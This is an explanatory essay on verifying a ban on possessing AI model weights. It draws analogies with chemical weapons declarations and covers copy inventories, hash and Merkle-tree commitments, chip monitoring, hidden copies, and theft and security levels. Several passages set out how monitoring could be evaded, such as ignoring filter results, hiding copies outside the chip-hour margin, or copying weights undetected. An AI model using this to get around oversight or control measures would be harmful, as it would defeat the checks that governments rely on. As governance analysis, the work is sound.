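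The High Court accepted in November 2025 that an "article" in copyright law could be intangible, as Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* explains. But it rejected Getty's claim because training had changed the weights without storing the pictures in them. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) quotes the judge's finding that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy".

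A week later, a Munich court reached a different result in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple requests. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that GEMA did not have to show where in the model the words were, only that the model could produce them recognisably. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* adds that the court still counted storage as probability values as a reproduction.

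The same court applied this reasoning to the music generator Suno in July 2026. According to the court's press release, published by DATEV, the judges compared the training songs with the generator's outputs and ruled out coincidence because the music was too long and complex.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty did not claim Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures. The London judge therefore did not have to settle a dispute like the one in Munich. Still, the Munich method would be more useful for a ban. An inspector could show that a model contains a forbidden ability by getting the model to use it, without finding the weights responsible. A failed attempt would prove less, because a different prompt might succeed.

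Location also matters in the London case, because the weights enter Britain only when somebody downloads Stable Diffusion (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Users of the web version send requests to servers abroad. A national ban on possessing a model would likewise miss people who use it on foreign servers, unless it also covered remote use.

None of these rulings is final. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had appealed, arguing that the Munich court misunderstood how models work. The Suno judgment was open to appeal when the court announced it. In London, the judge who gave Getty permission to appeal saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", according to Tobitt (2025), and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described that appeal as current on 23 November 2026. The Court of Appeal has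 to decide whether something can be an infringing copy without storing a copy of the work. If it agrees with Getty, English law could treat a weight file as unlawful because of how it was made, even if it stores no pictures.

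## Declaring stocks and declaring copies

Once a law has defined the banned item, each holder has to declare what it has, which gives inspectors a baseline for later checks. OPCW's *Article III* requires a new CWC member to declare, within 30 days, the chemical weapons it owns and any others in places under its control. A government must therefore declare shells on its territory even if they belong to another country.

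### What a chemical declaration lists

For each storage site, the state must give the name, the coordinates and a diagram showing the boundary and the bunkers. The treaty's verification annex, reproduced in OPCW's *A. Declarations*, sets the rules for the rest of the inventory. The state identifies each chemical by its scientific name and structural formula and gives the total weight at the site. It also lists each type of munition or container, with its size or calibre, the number of items and the weight of chemical in each. It must also declare empty munitions. For binary weapons, the state declares both ingredients and calculates how much agent they would produce if none were wasted.

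Suppose a depot holds 20,000 artillery shells, each filled with 3 kilograms of sarin. The state would declare the calibre, the number of shells, the amount of sarin in each and the total of 60 tonnes. Before visiting the site, an inspector could check that these figures agree.

The state must also report any weapons it has sent or received since 1946 in amounts above one tonne of a chemical per year. It must name the other country, give the dates and state as precisely as possible where the weapons are now. If both countries belong to the treaty, inspectors can compare their accounts.

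By the time the state submits its declaration, it must have secured its storage sites and stopped weapons from leaving them, except to be destroyed. Staff can do routine maintenance, but they can't replace the agent or the munition bodies. The inventory should therefore still be accurate when the inspectors arrive.

Inspectors come promptly, and the state gives them a list of buildings with the number of weapons of each type in each. They can count everything at the site, everything in buildings they choose, or every item of a type they choose. During the count they fit seals that would show if anyone removed stock, and they normally take the seals off when they finish.

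Counting shells does not show what is inside them, so inspectors select some for sampling and attach to each a unique tag designed to reveal tampering. The sampling can wait until the shell reaches the destruction plant, but it must happen before destruction operations end. Until a storage site is empty, inspectors monitor it with instruments and return at times the state cannot predict, usually with 48 hours' notice.

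Eight states declared the 72,304 tonnes destroyed by July 2023, according to NACWC's *Destruction*, a page from India's national authority for the treaty. About 97.5 per cent was Category 1, which covers weapons based on the most dangerous chemicals. The eight states were Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States, according to the New Delhi defence research institute IDSA (2021).

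Even this total has changed. A status report by OPCW (2015) put the declared stockpile at 72,524.542 tonnes, about 220 tonnes more than the amount eventually destroyed. States are allowed to withdraw declared chemicals for permitted uses, which might explain some of the difference. In June 2026, Syria's new government corrected the declaration it had inherited by adding munitions and three facilities, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, so the total may also need updating.

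### An inventory for one model

A declaration for an AI model could take much the same form. The holder would list every version of the model with its hash, file size and number of bits per weight. For each copy, the holder would state where it is, who controls it, and whether it is a file on a drive, a backup or a set of weights loaded into memory. The holder would also name every organisation it had ever sent the weights to. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a model registry that could hold related information, including who made each model, how it performed in tests, and how much computing went into making both the model and those it was built from.

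The law would need a rule for counting copies. For example, a large model is usually split across several chips, so eight parts in one machine should probably count as one copy.

As an illustration, suppose a developer runs its model on 4,500 machines to answer users' requests. It owns 4,000 of them, in six data centres, and rents the other 500 from two cloud companies. Each machine has one copy of the model in memory and another on its own drive so that it can restart quickly. Outside contractors and evaluators, who test the model for dangerous abilities, also have copies.

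| What the developer declares | Assumption | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights in storage | One in each of the six data centres | 6 |
| Compressed versions in storage | Two versions in each data centre | 12 |
| Training checkpoints | One kept for each day of a 90-day training run | 90 |
| Backups | One of the final weights, each compressed version and each checkpoint | 93 |
| The developer's own serving machines | 4,000 machines with two copies each | 8,000 |
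| Cloud hosts | 500 machines with two copies each, plus one copy in each host's storage | 1,002 |
| Contractors and evaluators | Five organisations with one copy each | 5 |
| Total | | 9,208 |

Serving machines hold 9,000 of these copies. The other 208 are easier to overlook. Many are checkpoints saved before the model was finished, but someone with a late checkpoint could finish the model without repeating most of the training.

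The total would also change from hour to hour. At night, when there are fewer requests, the developer might unload the model from 1,500 machines and use them for something else, which would reduce the count to 7,708 until morning. If each machine breaks down once every 50 days on average, about 90 fail each day, or nearly four an hour, and engineers load the model onto replacements. During an update, the machines might store both the old and new versions on their drives, which would add as many as 4,500 copies. A correct declaration could therefore become wrong within an hour even if nobody broke a rule.

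The chemical treaty largely avoids this problem by stopping movement out of storage sites. A developer could keep its count of copies fixed only by interrupting normal service. It would be more practical for the developer to declare each stored copy, list the serving machines that are allowed to hold the model, and log what those machines load.

Harack and colleagues describe a log they call a model tenancy ledger. Whenever a machine loads a model into memory, its hardware records the time and a fingerprint that identifies the model. If the hardware also recorded unloading, inspectors could work out how many copies were in memory at any past moment, though they would need a separate record of copies on drives. The ledger's reliability would probably depend on a secret key inside the hardware, and anyone who extracted the key might be able to forge entries.

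Inspectors could check the machines directly by sending every declared chip an unpredictable problem at the same moment. A chip could solve it in time only if the declared model were already in its memory. Harack and colleagues suggest a limit of about 50 milliseconds. Loading a model takes seconds or longer, so a chip running a different model could not switch in time, and because all the chips have to answer at once, none could answer for another. Finding a suitable problem is difficult, and Harack and colleagues leave that to future research. The check would also fail to detect machines missing from the declaration.

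### Committing to the list without handing over the weights

If a developer gave inspectors its weights to check, that would create another copy, which the developer would not control. It could give them hashes instead. For each copy, the developer would record the file's hash, the location and the date, add a long random number, and compute a hash of the whole record. The inspectors would receive only this second hash.

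The random number stops inspectors from guessing the rest of the list. All copies of one version have the same file hash, so without the random number, once the developer had revealed one record, an inspector could hash that file hash with likely locations and dates until the result matched another lodged hash.

When inspectors challenge an entry, the developer reveals the record and its random number. The inspectors compute the hash again, and if it matches the one they already have, the developer has not changed the record since lodging it. They then go to the location, watch a program they trust compute the hash of the file there, and compare it with the record. Hashing a file the size of Mistral Large 4 would take less than 18 minutes at one gigabyte a second, and the weights would not leave the building.

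The developer can lodge a single 32-byte code instead of 9,208 separate hashes. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until only one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If the developer adds dummy records to bring the total to 16,384 (2^14), it can prove that a particular record was in the tree by revealing 14 other hashes, or 448 bytes. Harack and colleagues note that a Merkle tree can initially conceal how many items a holder has as well as what they are. They were discussing logs from AI-enabled weapons, drawing on a 2013 proposal by Marc Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, but the same method would work for a list of model copies.

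The developer commits to its list before learning which site the inspectors want to visit, so it cannot rewrite the list afterwards. The inspectors can then check a random sample of entries. If 1 per cent of the 9,208 entries were false, checking 100 would give them a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, and checking 300 would raise it to 95 per cent. But sampling from the list would not find a copy that the developer left off it.

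A matching hash also doesn't prove that the file is the model the developer says it is. A dishonest developer could submit the hash of a harmless model and serve a different one. Chemical inspectors deal with the equivalent problem by sampling the contents of shells. AI inspectors could run the declared file and compare its answers with those from the public service. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest testing models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can run code both sides have approved without showing either side the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the developer used the same weights and code in its service.

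### Knowing where every copy is running

A government that lets a developer keep a model may still want to control its use, for instance by requiring a filter that blocks requests for help with making weapons. According to Scher and Thiergart, checking a rule like this requires that inspectors know about every running copy and that each of those copies has the required oversight. If the filter is on 4,499 machines and missing from one, somebody can use that one to design a weapon.

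The second condition is difficult because a developer could install the filter and then ignore its results. As a remedy, a data centre trusted by both sides could rerun a sample of past requests through the filter and compare the results with those the developer reported.

Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to meet the first condition is to keep the weights inside a small number of monitored data centres. The declaration would then list buildings, much as a chemical declaration lists storage sites, and the number of copies inside could change every hour as long as none left. The developer in the illustration would have to bring its two cloud hosts under the same monitoring or stop using them. It would also have to take back the copies held by contractors and evaluators, who could test the model on the developer's premises instead.

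In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated this approach as moderately feasible and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop. Developers already have reasons to protect their weights from thieves, but under a treaty, the company or government running the data centre might itself want to smuggle out a copy. Other countries would therefore need a way to check its security, probably continuously.

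They also consider encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but doubt that those chips would be secure enough. A more speculative idea is to run one small but essential part of the model in a monitored data centre and the rest elsewhere. Every user would then have to go through the monitored site, provided nobody could reproduce that part. Governments could also restrict what nearly all AI chips can run, but that is unlikely to work for a model that runs on consumer hardware, as a compressed version of Large 4 does on a single Apple desktop.

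Baker and colleagues start with the chips instead of the weights. They argue that because stored data takes up so little space, inspectors can account for large numbers of chips less intrusively than copies of the weights. Organisations would declare their large groups of AI chips and how they had used them, including the models involved, through technology designed to keep the details confidential. A declaration would be complete if it left out no large group of chips and no large use of them. This makes the task more manageable, but a complete declaration could still omit a copy on a drive or a few small machines.

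Baker and colleagues see one possible way to cover smaller uses too. The developer would encrypt the weights so that only chips with built-in monitoring could decrypt them. Inspectors might then be able to confirm that the model had stayed on those chips and that they knew about all its uses. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips are robust enough for this. Monitoring devices on network connections might also help, but power meters and similar sensors probably would not, because small uses could fall within their margin of error. In the illustration, a meter accurate to 1 per cent could miss 45 of the 4,500 machines. Whistleblowers would also be less dependable, because running a few copies takes very few people.

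### Honest mistakes

Holders can make honest mistakes in a declaration, and the chemical treaty allows for this. A state with incomplete records of transfers between 1946 and 1970 must report what it knows and explain the gaps. States may also leave out weapons they buried before 1977 that remain buried and weapons they dumped at sea before 1985. Exempting old copies from a ban on models would be a mistake, because an old backup drive may still hold a perfect copy of the weights, while a buried shell corrodes.

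The easiest copy to forget is probably an automatic backup. Suppose an engineer puts the weights in a project folder and the company's backup system copies the folder that night. The engineer deletes the folder the next day, but the backup remains. Somebody compiling the declaration from the official model store would miss it. The backup might show up in the backup system's log, or as a terabyte of stored data that the declaration does not explain.

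Retired machines are a similar problem, because their drives may still contain the model after they leave the data centre. An equipment register would list such a drive with no record that anyone had wiped or destroyed it. If a contractor kept its copy after a project ended, the developer's records would show that the developer had sent the weights but never received confirmation of their deletion. Requiring the contractor to file its own declaration would give inspectors a second chance to notice the remaining copy.

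Poor records can also list copies that no longer exist. An engineer who needs space might delete 30 old checkpoints and forget to update the inventory, so inspectors would find nothing at the declared locations. Only the access and transfer logs might show whether somebody had copied the files elsewhere first, and a company with a careless inventory may not have kept those logs.

Sometimes the file will be in the right place but have the wrong hash. A single damaged bit would change the hash, and so would converting the file to a different format. Inspectors could narrow down the cause if the developer had also submitted a hash for each one-gigabyte block of the file. For a model the size of Large 4, one mismatch among about 1,050 blocks would suggest a damaged drive. If almost every block differed, inspectors would have to compare the weights to tell whether the file was a converted copy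 or another model.

Inspectors may also count a model twice or miss it if the developer moves it from one machine to another during the count. They should be able to resolve the discrepancy by using the logs to reconstruct where every copy was at a single moment.

If the law punishes a late report as severely as a deliberate omission, an engineer who finds an old, undeclared backup has a reason to delete it quietly. Deleting it would remove one copy, but it could also destroy the evidence that somebody had made others from it.

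## Searching for what was not declared

Inspectors can confirm that the items in a declaration exist, but this does not show that the declaration is complete. Governments have left chemical and biological weapons out of their declarations both deliberately and by accident, and outsiders have often learned of the omissions only years later.

### Weapons that governments hid or forgot

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to let inspectors destroy them. Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and denied having a biological programme. That summer, Iraqi officials secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, with no inspectors present, and kept few records. In March 1992, Iraq admitted that it had concealed 89 ballistic missiles as well as chemical weapons, and said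 it had already destroyed most of them.

UN inspectors hadn't seen Iraq destroy the weapons, so they had to confirm it afterward, partly by digging up the remains. For example, Iraq eventually said that it had filled 157 bombs of one type with biological agents and destroyed them all in 1991. By the time the inspectors left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, they had accounted for 128.

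The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. But the New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 old chemical warheads, shells and bombs since the invasion. Iraq's account was roughly true despite these leftovers, but twelve years of effort had failed to confirm it.

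Albania seems to have lost track of its weapons. It had belonged to the CWC for more than five years when officials came across about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, in bunkers near the capital. The communist government, which fell in the early 1990s, had left it there. Albania declared the stock in 2003 and finished destroying it in 2007.

Libya declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent when it joined the treaty in 2004. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, the new authorities declared 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs filled with mustard agent, which Gaddafi's officials had hidden from inspectors for seven years.

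Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The attack killed at least 1,144 people, according to a count cited in Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. Syria gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of which specialists neutralised aboard an American ship. A plant in Texas destroyed the last of them at the start of 2016, and an OPCW spokesman announced that "one hundred percent has been destroyed", according to The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*. He was referring to the declared stock, and the head of the OPCW said at the time that it was still trying to clarify what Syria had declared.

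A decade later, the OPCW still could not call the declaration accurate and complete. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors had resolved only seven of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved.

The search sped up after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors visit suspected sites, interview former weapons experts and copy documents. In March 2026, OPCW (2026) said it had begun a complete inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions. In May, a team visiting undeclared locations found dozens of bombs and rockets. Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions and announced the detention of 18 people, according to Karabacak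 and Demir (2026), in *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*.

Syria then added three facilities to its declaration, one for production and two for storage, according to Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*. It also added a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. It is unclear how that number relates to the 54 bombs Syria had counted.

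France warned the Security Council in June that the May discovery was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of Syria's hidden programme, according to UN News' *Syria*. In early November, inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). During the search, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

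The Soviet Union ran a much larger hidden programme while it was a party to the BWC, which has no inspectors. Despite being one of the treaty's three depositaries, it expanded its secret biological weapons work in the 1970s, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force.

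### The material balance

Inspectors do not have to wait for a defector or a revolution. They can also look for missing weapons on paper, by working out how much agent a state could have made and comparing it with what the state can account for. This is called a material balance:

agent made = agent used + agent destroyed + agent lost + agent left

Inspectors use a state's purchases of precursors, the ingredients of a chemical agent, to estimate how much agent it made. Suppose a state bought 1,250 tonnes of a precursor and still has 50. If each tonne yields 0.75 tonnes of agent, the 1,200 tonnes it consumed made 900 tonnes of agent. The state used 500 tonnes in a war, and inspectors watched it destroy 380. If it lost none, 20 tonnes should be left.

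That answer depends heavily on the yield, because the remainder is a small difference between large, uncertain numbers. If the factory got 0.8 tonnes of agent from each tonne of precursor, 80 tonnes are left. If it got 0.7, it made only 840 tonnes, which is 40 less than it supposedly used and destroyed, so one of the other figures must be wrong.

This method helped expose Iraq's biological programme. UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, in 1988 alone. Its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that, and Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tonnes. Foreign suppliers had sales records that Iraq couldn't alter. In July 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted running an offensive biological programme. It admitted filling weapons with biological agents only in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law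 Hussein Kamel, who had overseen weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

The method was much worse at establishing what had happened to missing material. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. He said inspectors had to treat this agent as unaccounted for without evidence to the contrary.

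Searches after the invasion of Iraq found no hidden stockpile. Either a hidden depot or poor wartime record-keeping would have produced the gap in the figures. Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 made the gap harder to explain, because Iraq had few records of how much it destroyed and inspectors had to estimate one of the main figures in their calculation.

### Why a model has no such balance

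Copying a model uses up none of the ingredients that went into making it. Inspectors might estimate from chips and electricity how much computing a developer used for training, but that estimate would be the same whether the developer had one copy or ten thousand. If the developer declared the 9,208 copies in the earlier illustration but kept one more, no purchase record could reveal it.

Counting disk space would not help much either. A company with an exabyte (a million terabytes) of storage could fit Mistral Large 4 into about a millionth of it, so ordinary variation in how full the drives were would hide a copy.

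Inspectors can draw up something like a material balance for chip use. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors check the entries. The operator then tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

This calculation has the same weakness as the chemical one. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors cannot verify 2 per cent of them, that leaves 144,000 chip-hours unaccounted for. At a thousand trillion useful operations a second per chip, that is enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations, or half the threshold at which MIRI's proposed treaty would prohibit a training run. After two months, the operator could have completed a prohibited run within the margin of error. Even perfect accounts of chip-hours would not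 detect copying of model weights, because copying requires no AI chips.

### What a hidden model leaves behind

Without a material balance, inspectors have to look for traces. Most traces come from making or using the model, and very few from storing it.

| Trace | When it appears | What a dormant copy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs, chip purchases and power use | During training | Nothing |
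| Access and transfer logs | When someone copies or moves the file | One entry, if the system keeps a log |
| Chips, electricity and cooling used to run the model | Only when it runs | Nothing |
| Network traffic to and from users | Only when people use it remotely | Nothing |
| Recognisable outputs | Only when someone uses it and others see the results | Nothing |
| Staff who know about it | From the time they find out | Perhaps one person |
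| The file itself | As long as it exists | A terabyte or less on a drive |

Training a large model is fairly conspicuous. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that it requires chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. He warns that a system that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors would then know that the model had existed, as they knew that Iraq had made chemical weapons, but not whether a copy remained.

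Running a model also leaves traces, but how many depends on the scale. A company serving millions of people needs data centres, engineers and a network connection, while one person running a compressed model on a desktop computer uses a little more electricity. Outputs might expose an undeclared service with many users, for instance if they matched a fingerprint the original developer had planted, but they would not expose someone who kept them private.

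A dormant copy can sit on an unplugged drive, using no electricity and sending no data. To find it, an inspector has to get hold of the drive and read it. If the holder has encrypted the file, the inspector also needs the key, or at least a witness who knows what the file is.

Searching drives is also more intrusive than counting chips. The drives that might hold a hidden model also hold trade secrets, personal records and, in a government building, military plans. Daley argues that giving inspectors enough access to confirm compliance can reveal valuable secrets, so the inspected country restricts access, which leaves more doubt and leads the other side to demand more access. A chemical inspector can look for shells in a bunker without reading the army's files, though the inspector may still learn military secrets.

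Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. Three of them monitor chips, so they would not detect a file of model weights that nobody was running. The other three (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work) might detect it.

People and documents exposed many of the hidden weapons. But the Soviet case suggests that a secret may not leak quickly just because many people know it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, put its staff at more than 30,000, yet no senior scientist defected and revealed its scale until 1989. Employees of a private company in an open country can speak out more easily, but hiding a file may take only one engineer.

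Inspectors would be more likely to find a copy of the weights that had once been part of normal business, because a backup log, an old email or an engineer's notes might record its creation. Syria's new government says it has handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Inspectors can use documents like these to work out where to look. Someone who secretly copied the weights onto a personal drive may not have created any.

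### Finding 99 per cent

Suppose a state has 1,000 tonnes of nerve agent and inspectors find 99 per cent of it. The remaining 10 tonnes could still kill a great many people, but the state has lost most of its ability to fight a chemical war. It would need a factory, ingredients and time to replace what it lost.

Suppose a developer has 200 copies of a banned model and inspectors find 99 per cent of them. Each of the two remaining copies can still do everything the model could do before. If copying takes 14 minutes and the developer has enough drives and fast connections, the number of copies can double every 14 minutes, going from two to 256 in 98 minutes.

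A search for copies therefore has to find all of them. If inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, and each result is independent of the others, then for *n* copies:

chance of finding every copy = 0.99^*n*

Suppose inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of finding each undeclared copy of a model's weights, independently of the others. They would then have an 82 per cent chance of finding all the copies if there were 20. If there were 200, the chance would be only 13 per cent, so they would probably miss at least one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all 200, they would need a 99.97 per cent chance of finding each.

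Copies in the same place tend to be found or missed together. Suppose the 200 copies are in ten data centres, 20 in each, and inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of finding each centre and, with it, every copy inside. The chance of finding all 200 copies is then 0.99^10, or 90 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if each copy has an independent 99 per cent chance of being found. One discovery can also lead to another, for example when a log on a seized server lists the other places that received the file.

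The assumption of equal chances is more dangerous, because someone who wants to keep a copy will not hide it at random. Suppose inspectors are certain to find 199 copies in ordinary storage but have only a 10 per cent chance of finding the last, which an engineer has buried in a garden. Their average chance of finding each copy is 99.55 per cent, higher than before, but their chance of finding all 200 is only 10 per cent. Improving the search of ordinary storage would not change this result, because it depends almost entirely on the best-hidden copy.

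Inspectors also can't know they have found 99 per cent of the copies unless they know how many there were. They could estimate the total by sending two teams to search separately. If each team finds 80 copies and 64 are on both lists, each has found 80 per cent of the other's copies, which suggests a total of 100. Together they have found 96, so four are probably missing. But this works only if every copy has a reasonable chance of being found. A drive hidden in a garden would probably be missing from both lists and so would not affect the estimate.

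Governments would therefore have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. He argues that both numbers were political judgements rather than results from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Governments would face a harder choice with a ban on possessing models, because they would have to accept a small chance that an entire model survives.

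### A copy that nobody can run unobserved

There is a good case that a hidden copy matters little if its holder can't use it. If governments monitored all the hardware capable of running the model, the holder couldn't use the copy without getting caught. Inspectors could then concentrate on chips and accept that they will miss some files.

Whether this works depends first on the size of the model. MIRI's proposed treaty would leave 16 H100 chips unmonitored, which is enough to run Large 4. A model ten times larger would need at least 132 for its weights alone, or about 28 if it were compressed as heavily as the smallest version of Large 4. The limit would therefore stop someone from running the larger model efficiently in secret, but it would not stop the use of Large 4. A patient user could also get around the limit by running a model slowly in ordinary computer memory, on machines that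 the treaty does not count as AI chips.

A desktop computer running Large 4 is much too slow to replace a company's workforce or run thousands of cyberattacks at once, but it would be fast enough to give one person instructions for making a weapon, if the model could provide them. Monitoring large groups of chips therefore protects against dangers that require a lot of computing, but not against serious harm that could come from a few thousand words of a model's output.

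The argument is weakest when the holder is a state. A company has to hide its copy from its own government's inspectors, but a government can expel foreign inspectors and then load the model in its own data centres. It would not need to build a factory first, as it might to restart chemical weapons production. The expulsion would alert other governments, but they might have only hours to respond before the model was running.

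Monitoring can also fail without anyone planning it. OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March 2026 because of threats in the region, and the OPCW did not send a team to search undeclared sites again until the beginning of May. Arab News reports that Syria's ambassador to the UN has said Israeli attacks sometimes completely halted the destruction work. Six weeks without inspectors might let someone move a few shells, but someone with a hidden model and an unmonitored data centre could use the model for that whole period, then delete the logs and put the drive away again.

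A hidden copy of a very large model is probably a minor problem if it is in private hands in a country that reliably controls its chips. But those controls have to last as long as the copy does, and they protect less whenever better compression or cheaper hardware lets the model run on fewer chips.

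## Stolen, leaked and published copies

Stealing a shell lowers the number that inspectors count, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. If someone copied the weights of the developer in the earlier illustration, inspectors would still find all 9,208 declared copies in place with matching hashes, and would approve a list that omitted the stolen copy.

A ban therefore has to make holders report thefts as well as the weights they hold. Anthropic's (2026) proposed framework for AI legislation classes the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. But a developer can report only a theft it has noticed. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced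 states had never become public.

The consequences of a theft depend on who the thief is. An intelligence service would probably keep its copy secret, which would add one hidden copy in a country that inspectors may be unable to search. A thief who posts the file online has in effect published the model.

### How well companies guard their weights

RAND focused on weights because they contain the results of all a developer's spending on training, and a thief needs little else to use them. By its figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run. At that rate, a thief could generate a million tokens for under $5, without the developer's filters or monitoring.

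*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, draws on interviews with 32 experts and sets out five security levels, which have become the usual scale for how well weights are protected from theft. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One way to guard the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Log access to them |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep them only on servers and monitor copies across the network |
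| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Let staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Keep them on an isolated network |

The SL4 limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are far larger than the text it produces. If the machines that hold Mistral Large 4 could send out only one megabit a second, they could send about 30,000 tokens of text a second, but copying out the 8-bit weights would take 97 days. The smallest compressed version would take about 22 days, which would give the company some time to notice.

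In *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, the speaker says that companies do not generally publish the security level they have reached, and that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 standard, which covers both misuse of its models and theft of their weights. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but writes that it cannot promise a particular level of protection against future attackers.

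An outside assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, meaning they could probably stop criminals and insiders but not a determined state. A review of developers' safety claims, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, argues that SL3 is appropriate for the models it covered because the main concern was theft by criminals. A treaty would require stronger security because the other parties to it are states.

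Higher levels are some way off. SL4 appears in the industry-wide recommendations of Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In explaining that policy, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains a first draft of what SL5 would require of a data centre. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

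A company also has to protect its weights everywhere it sends them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists models running on the company's own service and on clouds owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also lists versions for the US government on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds.

If a government ordered a company with SL3 security to destroy a model, the company might delete every copy it had while a foreign intelligence service kept a stolen one. Governments negotiating a ban would know this. Each might hesitate to give up its own best model because it could not rule out that a rival had already stolen a copy, and the rival could not prove that it hadn't.

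### Leaks so far

In its report, RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The clear case is Meta's LLaMA. Meta had offered the model only to researchers it approved, but in March 2023 the weights appeared online for anyone to download. The Verge reported that the researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the official ones and found they matched. Meta would not discuss whether the leak was genuine.

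A Mistral model leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had released a compressed version of an older model. Mistral could have kept a perfect inventory of its own servers and still lost control of the weights, because the leaked copy came from a customer.

No theft of a leading developer's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to have become public. That is weak evidence that none took place, because victims rarely reveal attacks by states. The publicly reported incidents at Anthropic in 2026 did not involve stolen weights. In March, the company accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). In April, Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders had been using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic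 had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access.

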